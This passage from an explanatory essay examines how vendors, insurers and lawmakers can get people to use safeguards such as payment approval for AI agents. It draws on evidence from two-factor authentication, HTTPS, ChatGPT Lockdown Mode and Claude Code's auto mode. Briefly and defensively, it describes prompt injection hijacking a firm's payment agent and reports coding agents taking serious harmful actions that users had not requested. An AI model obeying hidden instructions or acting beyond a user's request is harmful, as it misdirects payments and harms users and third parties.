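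Preliminary second-year results in J-PAL's *Text Message Reminders and Incentives to Save in Bolivia* suggest that the effect of reminders may also decrease over time. Karlan and colleagues suspect that some people eventually stop paying attention to them, and propose using reminders to prompt a single step with lasting consequences, such as setting up an automatic payment.

### Friends who use the safeguard

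People may also notice a safeguard because others use it. Das, Kramer and colleagues (2014), in *Increasing Security Sensitivity With Social Proof*, showed 50,000 Facebook users one of eight announcements about three security features. Seven of the eight mentioned the user's friends. The most effective announcement simply gave the number of friends who used such features. It led 37% more viewers to explore the features than the announcement that did not mention friends.

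Announcements that mentioned friends led more people to adopt the features, but only because more people explored them. Among those who explored, the adoption rate was the same whether or not the announcement had mentioned friends. For example, if 100 of every 1,000 viewers explored after an ordinary announcement and 20 of those adopted a feature, then 137 would explore and about 27 would adopt after an announcement that gave the number of friends.

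This result is encouraging for anyone trying to raise awareness, because the message could easily have lowered the adoption rate by bringing in people less interested than those who would have looked anyway. But exploring a feature takes some interest, so people who click on an announcement are probably more willing to adopt a tool than people who merely hear about a danger.

Friends can also discourage people from using security tools. *How Us Shady Geeks Put Others Off Security* (Das, 2021) describes an analysis of Facebook users in which people with just a few friends who used two-factor authentication were less likely to use it than similar people with no such friends. Only people with many such friends were more likely to use it. Das, one of the researchers, suggests that people associate security tools with the sort of person who adopts them first, and do not want to seem paranoid.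 The analysis was not an experiment, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Das still treats the explanation as unproven, and in *The paranoia-disaffiliation hypothesis* invites other researchers to test it.

The two findings seem to conflict, since the announcement worked by telling people about their friends. One possible explanation is that the announcement gave a number without showing which friends it counted, so people did not think of a particular worrier. The discouraging effect also depended on the type of feature, and did not appear for Trusted Contacts, which let users choose friends to vouch for them if they were locked out. In *Social Cybersecurity*, Das concludes that social influence helps security features that other people can see or take part in, and often hurts those they can't.

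People outside a firm cannot see whether it uses payment approval. A vendor could show them by adding a line to each payment notice saying that a person approved the payment. Suppliers would then see that their customers use approval, and some might look for the same setting.

### Warnings that people stop noticing

Facebook has also tested different versions of such prompts. In *Driving 2FA Adoption at Scale*, Golla, Ho and colleagues ran experiments with an average of about 622,000 users each and counted how many clicked to turn on two-factor authentication. Clicks rose by over 30% when prompts stressed the user's own responsibility for security, by nearly 30% when they explained how the feature works, and by over 20% when they blocked the whole screen. These are relative increases in clicks, and some users may have given up during set-up or turned the feature off later.

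A prompt that blocks the screen gets attention by interrupting people, but they may respond less each time they see it, which psychologists call habituation. Habituation can weaken the safeguard itself, because people used to approving logins on their phones may approve an attacker's login by reflex. Golla and colleagues mention one remedy: display three codes and have the user select the right one.

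The wholesaler's owner could develop the same reflex. If the agent makes 40 payments a week and the owner has to approve each one, that is 2,080 approvals a year, of which perhaps one or none is fraudulent. If only payments to new accounts need approval, and there are four a week, the owner has 208 a year to approve and is more likely to read them. The system could also ask the owner for the last four digits of the supplier's account number, taken from an old invoice. An owner who has to look up the number would notice if the payment was going to a different account.

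Habituation is not the only reason people disregard warnings. Golla and colleagues cite research by Akhawe and others which found that people often do look at browser warnings, contrary to earlier claims. Felt and others then redesigned the warnings that browsers display when a website's connection may not be secure. The new warnings were short and specific, avoided technical jargon and visually emphasised the safer choice, and users followed them substantially more often. Some of that improvement may have come from the design's novelty and could fade. Still, a vendor whose customers dismiss a warning should check whether they understand it before concluding that they are tired of it.

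### Jobs, children and extinction

People who warn about AI disagree about which dangers to emphasise. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of human extinction have failed to mobilise the public. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Messages about extinction did worst in every demographic group.

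They offer three psychological explanations. People avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate how quickly exponential growth adds up, and engage less with dangers they cannot connect to their own lives. They also note that internet searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through several prominent warnings about extinction, then rose in late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to AI chatbots.

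The 1983 film *The Day After* is an apparent counterexample, because it influenced public opinion even though it depicted a nuclear war, which had never happened. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that nuclear war was not abstract in 1983, because people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. Their explanation is plausible, but it also suggests that people can take an extreme danger seriously if they have something concrete to compare it with.

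The message tests show which subjects move people, but not whether those people support the policies the campaigners want. Someone worried about jobs may demand better unemployment benefits, which would do nothing to prevent a catastrophe. The researchers also work for campaigning, communications and policy groups, so they have a professional interest in finding a message that works.

Getting people to take political action is also different from getting them to use a safeguard. A parent may read about a child harmed by a chatbot and sign a petition, yet never open the parental controls on the family's account. The wholesaler's owner might switch on payment approval and still oppose any regulation of AI. A campaigner may only need people to think of a danger when they vote or write to a politician, but a vendor needs people to think of it when they choose a setting, and has to tell them what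 to do.

Concrete messages may help with both. Households in Bangladesh changed wells after learning about their own water, and the savings reminders worked best when they mentioned the customer's own goal. A story about a builders' merchant that paid a false invoice should therefore be more useful to the wholesaler than a warning about AI in general. But this is an inference from evidence on wells and savings accounts, and the message tests did not measure whether anyone adopted a safeguard.

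### Exaggeration and the competition for attention

Sellers of safeguards may be tempted to exaggerate the danger, and this might work at first. Television viewers bought flood insurance whether or not the flood was relevant to them, and managers saved millions of dollars after a near miss. In the wholesaler's case, a 2% yearly chance of losing $20,000 is an expected loss of $400 a year. A frightened owner who buys a monitoring service for $100 a month spends $1,200 a year, three times the expected loss, even though spending a minute a week approving payments to new accounts would remove most of the risk.

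Exaggeration can also make later warnings less effective. At a 2% yearly risk, 98 of every 100 firms warned will have no attack the next year. Some owners will decide that the warning was false and drop the cheap safeguard along with the expensive one. Owners may dismiss honest warnings for the same reason, but a vendor that gave the real odds can at least point out that it predicted a quiet year.

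Even accurate warnings compete for an owner's attention, so each sender has a reason to send more, although senders gain nothing if they all do. Suppose an owner receives one security notice a month from each of 50 senders and reads five at random. Each notice has a 10% chance of being read. If one sender starts sending two a month, the owner will read an average of about 0.2 notices a month from that sender, up from 0.1. If all 50 senders do the same, the average for each returns to 0.1, and the owner has 50 more notices to delete.

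Some businesses already feel overwhelmed. In the interviews for DSIT, a manager at a medium-sized firm wondered whether there was "a saturation point with government", and owners of small businesses asked for simple guides on what to think about. A trade association could help by sending its members one notice a month about a single danger and its remedy, though it would have to leave out most of the dangers its members face, including some they have never heard of.

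## When should protection not wait for people to ask?

A notice from a trade association protects only the members who read it and act on it. If the vendor of the wholesaler's AI agent switches on payment approval for every customer, the owner is protected without reading anything. Somebody still has to know about prompt injection, but that can be a specialist instead of the owner. Large customers, insurers and lawmakers can also introduce safeguards that users would never have requested.

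| Route | Who must know about the danger | What the wholesaler's owner must do |
|---|---|---|
| Safe default (the setting that applies when a user chooses nothing) | The vendor's designers | Leave the setting alone |
| Safeguard built into the product, with no off switch | The vendor's engineers | Nothing |
| Purchasing requirement | A large customer's purchasing staff | Meet the customer's terms |
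| Insurance condition | The insurer's underwriters, who decide what to cover and at what price | Meet the condition or lose the cover |
| Law | Legislators and regulators | Obey it, if it covers small firms |

An owner who switches on approval because a customer or insurer demands it needs to know about the demand, but not about the attack.

### When a default is worth having

In the earlier invented example, 14.4% of firms adopted payment approval voluntarily. If the vendor switches it on for everyone and 10% of firms switch it off, 90% of firms use it, more than six times as many.

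But a default also reaches firms for which protection costs more than it saves. Suppose a vendor has 1,000 customers, and approving payments to new accounts costs each of them $26 a year in time. For 600 of them, approval prevents an average of $300 a year in losses. The other 400 have banks that would refund most of the stolen money, so approval saves them only $10. All 144 firms that adopt approval under opt-in are in the first group, and all 100 that switch it off under the default are in the second. The table also shows a stricter version, in which the owner approves every payment at a cost of $260 a year.

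| | Firms using approval | Yearly net benefit, new accounts only | Yearly net benefit, every payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-in | 144 | $39,456 | $5,760 |
| Default | 900 | $159,600 | −$51,000 |

The light version is worth four times as much when it is on by default as when it is optional, although 300 firms lose $16 each. The strict version does some good as an option, but making it the default does a lot of harm because it takes up the time of firms that don't need it. More than 10% of firms would probably switch it off, including some that do need it. A vendor therefore has to know what a safeguard costs the customers who gain least, as well as what it saves the others.

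### Google's automatic enrolment

Few people turned on two-factor authentication for their Google accounts when Google left it to them. In 2021 Google began turning it on for them. *Making you safer with 2SV* (Kim, 2022) reports that by February 2022 Google had automatically enrolled over 150 million people and had also required it for over 2 million YouTube creators. Compromised accounts among these users fell by 50%.

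That result is less certain than the enrolment figures. Google compared enrolled users with users it had not enrolled (9to5Google, 2022), and it had not chosen the two groups at random. HotHardware's *Google Claims Forcing 2FA On 150M User Accounts Led To 50 Percent* (2022) notes that enrolment began with suitably configured accounts. If those belonged to more careful people, the extra login step explains less of the fall. Engadget's *Google says default 2FA cut account breaches in half* (2022) points out that Google did not say how many accounts had been compromised, so the fall could have been from 2% to 1%, or from 0.02% to 0.01%. Kim also doesn't say how many people turned the feature off again.

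Still, a very large number of people gained a safeguard that most had probably never looked for. Google was also stricter with video publishers, some of whom have large audiences that a thief could exploit. A vendor of AI agents could similarly make approval the default for most customers and require it for those whose agents can spend large sums.

### How the web became encrypted

HTTPS encrypts a website's traffic so that somebody on the same network cannot read or alter the page. The site needs a certificate for this, which also lets the browser check that it has reached the right site. Only the site's owner can install one, so a visitor who worries about eavesdropping can do little except leave.

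Before 2015, certificates were often expensive and took complicated manual work to install, and people weren't convinced that they needed encryption, according to Let's Encrypt's *Ten Years as a Free, Open, and Automated Certificate Authority* (2025). Only 39% of page loads used HTTPS. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit project, began issuing free certificates that September, with software to obtain and renew them automatically. Internet Security Research Group's *10 years* (2025), by the project's parent organisation, describes what followed. In about five years the encrypted share of connections rose from below 30% to around 80% worldwide, and it is now close to 95% in the United States. (The starting figures differ because the sources count different things.)

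Many website owners could get encryption without deciding anything, simply by having a site with a host that provided it. In September 2018, Let's Encrypt issued a million certificates in one day for the first time, partly because Squarespace and Shopify, which host websites and online shops for small businesses, had connected their systems to it.

We can't tell how much of the growth came from the price, the automation or pressure from browsers, which began to label unencrypted pages "Not Secure". Aas (2025) writes in *A Note from our Executive Director* that Let's Encrypt "can't claim all the credit".

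Growth then stalled, even though certificates were free. In Google's Chrome browser, the encrypted share had reached 95–99% by about 2020 and hardly moved afterwards. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) examined the remaining unencrypted traffic. Much of it went to private addresses, such as office networks, where certificates are still hard to get. Google also contacted companies responsible for many of the unencrypted visits to public sites. For many of them, switching would not be especially hard, but it "simply has not received attention". Some sites used an unencrypted connection only to redirect visitors to an encrypted page, so nobody saw a warning. This is good evidence that lack of attention can hold back adoption of a safeguard even when it is free.

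From 2022, Chrome users could choose a setting that asks permission before opening an unencrypted site. Google turned it on for more than a billion users with enhanced protection in early 2026, and for everyone that October. DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues explain in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (2026) that people can overlook the "Not Secure" label, which appears only after the connection has exposed their data.

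Google first ran a trial, in which the median user saw fewer than one warning a week, partly because Chrome does not keep warning people about an unencrypted site they visit regularly. Anyone can continue to the site or turn the setting off. Warning people by default was practical because most of the web was already encrypted. In 2015, when more than half of page loads were unencrypted, the same default would have produced far more warnings.

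### Protections in AI products

Some protections against prompt injection in ChatGPT are always on. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) lists several, including sandboxing (isolating a program from other systems), monitoring, and measures against web links that would leak private data.

Lockdown Mode, a stronger protection, is optional. It limits web browsing to stored copies of pages and turns off features such as Agent Mode, so an attacker has fewer ways to get data out. OpenAI offered it to organisations in February 2026 and to personal accounts in June, and calls it "not necessary for most users". OpenAI's announcement includes no usage figures. People with personal accounts have to find it in their security settings, and somebody who has never heard of prompt injection has little reason to look there.

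Lockdown Mode would make a poor default, though, because it removes much of what makes the product useful. The wholesaler's owner, who wants an agent, could hardly use it. The mode also leaves some danger. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, a hidden instruction in an uploaded file can still lead ChatGPT to give a wrong answer.

OpenAI also puts an "Elevated Risk" label on certain features, such as internet access for its coding agent Codex. The explanation appears on the screen where users grant that access, so they don't have to look for it.

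A safe default can become less effective over time, as happened with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) describes how the agent originally asked for approval before every file change and command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point bypassed the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and 25% of interactive sessions began with the checks bypassed. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*, summarising earlier research by Anthropic, reports that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

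In August 2026 Anthropic replaced these requests on its individual and team plans with "auto mode", in which a separate automated check reviews each action and blocks the ones that look dangerous. Anthropic had earlier compared the requests with the automated check in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, one approval request was changed to show a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of testers refused it, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

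Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Those are fair objections, but the gap is very wide. The evidence from real use is weaker because users were not assigned to a mode at random. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested.

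Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed, but only 3% of individual requests. People may give more thought to a few large decisions than to many small ones, which is another reason to ask the wholesaler's owner only about new accounts. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

ChatGPT for Teens, announced in August 2026, automatically applies some protections to any account that OpenAI's software identifies as belonging to someone under 18, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Changed How ChatGPT Works for Teens*. Parents can also set quiet hours, turn off voice conversations and receive alerts about possible self-harm, but only if they and their teenager link their accounts. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* explains that one must send an invitation and the other must accept it. A parent who has never thought about chatbots and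 self-harm probably won't send one.

### Customers and insurers who set the terms

Most organisations buy AI instead of building it, so purchasing staff can affect how many firms use AI safety tools. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) reports that purchasing teams are beginning to write AI governance into contracts. For example, a large construction company could require all its suppliers, including the wholesaler, to use payment approval, because criminals who control a supplier's agent could use it to send false invoices.

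techUK also reports that investors are asking for evidence of AI assurance, and that insurers consider assurance practices when deciding what to cover. It names no insurers and no specific conditions, and its members include companies that sell assurance, so this is weak evidence of how common such terms are.

If payment approval prevents an average of $300 a year in losses, as in the earlier example, an insurer could offer a $200 discount to owners who use it and still save money. The discount would give owners a reason to use approval even if they know nothing about hidden instructions.

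However, the insurer would need enough data on attacks to trust that estimate, and the owner would need to have insurance. In the UK breaches survey, the most common reason for having no cyber insurance was not knowing that it existed. Those firms would have to learn about cyber insurance before an insurance condition could protect them.

### The UK's plans for AI assurance

The UK government wants the market for AI assurance to grow. It estimates that the market was worth £1.01 billion in 2024 and thinks it could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to using AI fall. Its plan mainly concerns the supply and quality of assurance.

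The government considered certifying the people who assess AI systems, certifying the methods they use, or accrediting the firms they work for. It chose to start by certifying people. Certifying methods can be slow and expensive, and people might take a certificate to mean that experts agree on a method when they don't. Accrediting firms would be premature because few suitable standards exist.

A consortium chaired by BCS, a professional body for IT, began work in June 2026. In its first year it is due to write a voluntary code of ethics, define the skills that assessors need, and list the information they need from clients. Professional certification could follow, probably starting with auditors of AI systems. The government also set aside £11 million for new assurance methods, with the first applications due in spring 2026.

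These measures could help a customer who is already looking for an auditor find a good one. They do not require anyone to hire one, and the wholesaler's owner isn't looking. A quality mark on the agent itself might help an owner who knows nothing about the danger, but the plan did not cover certifying AI products.

### What the law requires, and of whom

Three American states have passed laws on the most advanced, or "frontier", AI models. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describe the laws' main requirements. The European Union's AI Act covers more of the people who use AI. The table gives its duties as passed in 2024.

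| Law | Who must comply | Main requirements | Does it bind the wholesaler? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Large frontier developers, with some duties for smaller ones | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | No |
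| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Undergo a yearly independent audit, starting in 2028 | No |
| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable general-purpose models | Companies that provide the models | Test the models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents | No |
| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk uses | Providers and deployers of AI for purposes such as hiring | Deployers must follow the instructions, have competent people oversee the system and keep logs | Only if it uses AI for such a purpose |
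| EU AI Act, AI literacy | All providers and deployers | Take steps to ensure that staff understand AI well enough for their work | Yes, if it is in the EU |

The literacy rule applies most directly to the wholesaler, but it is the least specific, and in late 2025 the European Commission proposed softening it. A firm could send everyone on an AI course that never mentions prompt injection. Paying suppliers' invoices is not one of the uses the Act classes as high-risk.

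The rules for large developers may still help the wholesaler, since safer models protect everyone who uses them. Penalties give those developers a reason to comply. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. But these rules mainly cover very serious harm, and none requires a vendor to switch on payment approval.

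Courts can also order protections that users have not requested. In August 2026 a New Mexico court told Meta to overhaul its safeguards for teenagers on Facebook and Instagram, including some that involve AI chatbots, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*.

### Preparing for tools that do not exist yet

A vendor can switch on only a safeguard that already exists. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) proposes to prepare the way for useful AI tools before they arrive. Forethought is a research organisation concerned with existential risks, such as human extinction. The paper's examples include AI systems that forecast new dangers, help rival governments or companies negotiate, or automate AI safety research.

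Companies would eventually build many of these tools, but Forethought argues that even a small delay can matter when AI is advancing quickly, because a dangerous capability may arrive before the tool that protects people from it. For instance, screening that stops people from making new pandemic viruses is most useful if it starts before AI makes such viruses easier to design.

One way to save time is to remove barriers to adoption that are unrelated to the AI's quality. Developers can design a simple interface, build a brand that people trust, and add privacy technology that cautious users will demand. Important institutions can prepare to adopt a tool quickly. A health ministry, for example, might decide now who will receive AI forecasts of epidemics and what that person may do about them, and practise with today's forecasting systems.

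Forethought estimates that such efforts might bring an obviously profitable tool forward by only weeks or months, but a less profitable or "harder to envision" one by many months or even years. These are untested judgements. The people who prepare also have to guess correctly which tools will matter. An institution that is ready to adopt tools quickly may also adopt harmful ones quickly. Some tools may be better adopted slowly, since Forethought itself warns that AI for coordination could help a small group seize power.

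### Choice and false confidence

Making decisions for people is paternalistic, even when the decisions are good. Supporters of defaults reply that people can switch them off, and that someone who has never heard of a danger has not made a choice for the default to override. But that person may not know about the setting either, so being able to change it is of little use to them. For example, an owner whose payments to new suppliers are late might blame the bank. The vendor can address this by explaining the approval step when it holds the first payment and putting the off switch beside the explanation.

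The objection is stronger against a safeguard that people can't switch off. Requiring one is easiest to defend when it protects other people, such as customers who would receive false invoices if the wholesaler's agent were hijacked. An owner who risks only the firm's own money has a better claim to decide whether to use the safeguard.

Companies also choose defaults that suit themselves. Auto mode interrupts users less, and Anthropic reports that its business customers who use it submit about 25% more code changes. In the Australian study of shadow AI, suppliers had increased the risk by turning on new AI features by default before their customers could assess them.

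People may also trust protection that doesn't work. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* tested ChatGPT with more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch of the teen version, and rated it an unacceptable risk for children. Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, and no alert reached the linked parent. The institute fears that the product could give parents "false confidence". OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its process for linking accounts, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026).

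Alerts could do harm if they make parents much less watchful. Suppose, as an invented example, that parents notice half of all crises by themselves, and alerts catch 30% of the crises they miss. If parents stay as watchful as before, they learn of 65% of crises. If they relax and notice only 20% by themselves, they learn of 44%, less than the 50% they noticed without alerts. With these numbers, the alerts help as long as parents still notice at least 29% of crises by themselves.

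False confidence matters less for the wholesaler's owner, who already assumes the agent is safe and so can't become much less careful about hidden instructions. It is a bigger problem with protections that companies advertise to people who are already worried.

Invisible protection can also lose its funding. Let's Encrypt wants most site owners never to have to think about certificates, but it depends on donors and sponsors. Its parent organisation warns that people who take the service for granted may stop supporting it.

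### When the people who make the rules are wrong

A rule can keep a poor safeguard in use after a better one appears. If a law in early 2026 had required a person to approve every command from a coding agent, Anthropic could not have replaced those approvals with a check that caught over six times as many dangerous commands in its experiment. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced that from March 2027 the browser will stop trusting organisations that issue certificates with a type of key called ECDSA P-256. Most people who browse the web will never need to know why. Google can make that change within months, while a legislature that had written this type of key into law would probably take longer.

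Lawmakers can instead require a result and let companies choose the method. Such a rule lasts longer but is vaguer. In *Building Trust*, Sidhpurwala, Mollett and colleagues (2024) argue that the EU AI Act sets out the results it expects without saying how to achieve them, so companies will comply in very different ways and regulators will find the Act hard to enforce. They also consider voluntary rules insufficient for serious safety and security problems.

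Vague rules make it easier to comply only on paper. An insurer might ask whether a person approves the agent's payments, and the owner could truthfully answer yes while approving all of them without looking. The insurer would learn more by sending a few harmless test invoices, with the owner's permission, and counting how many the owner approves. Illinois will use independent auditors to check what large developers do, but the UK government admits that the quality of AI auditing is uncertain.

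Rule-makers can also be as unaware as anyone else. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, had no separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind that now run ChatGPT and most AI agents. Lawmakers added those rules during the negotiations. Defaults have the same weakness, since a vendor will not switch on protection against an attack it has never thought of.

Incident reports can show rule-makers what they have missed. But the state laws require large developers to report critical safety incidents, so a regulator might never learn from these reports that a dozen small wholesalers had each lost $20,000 through an agent. Banks and insurers would probably hear about such losses sooner, because the victims would ask them for the money back.
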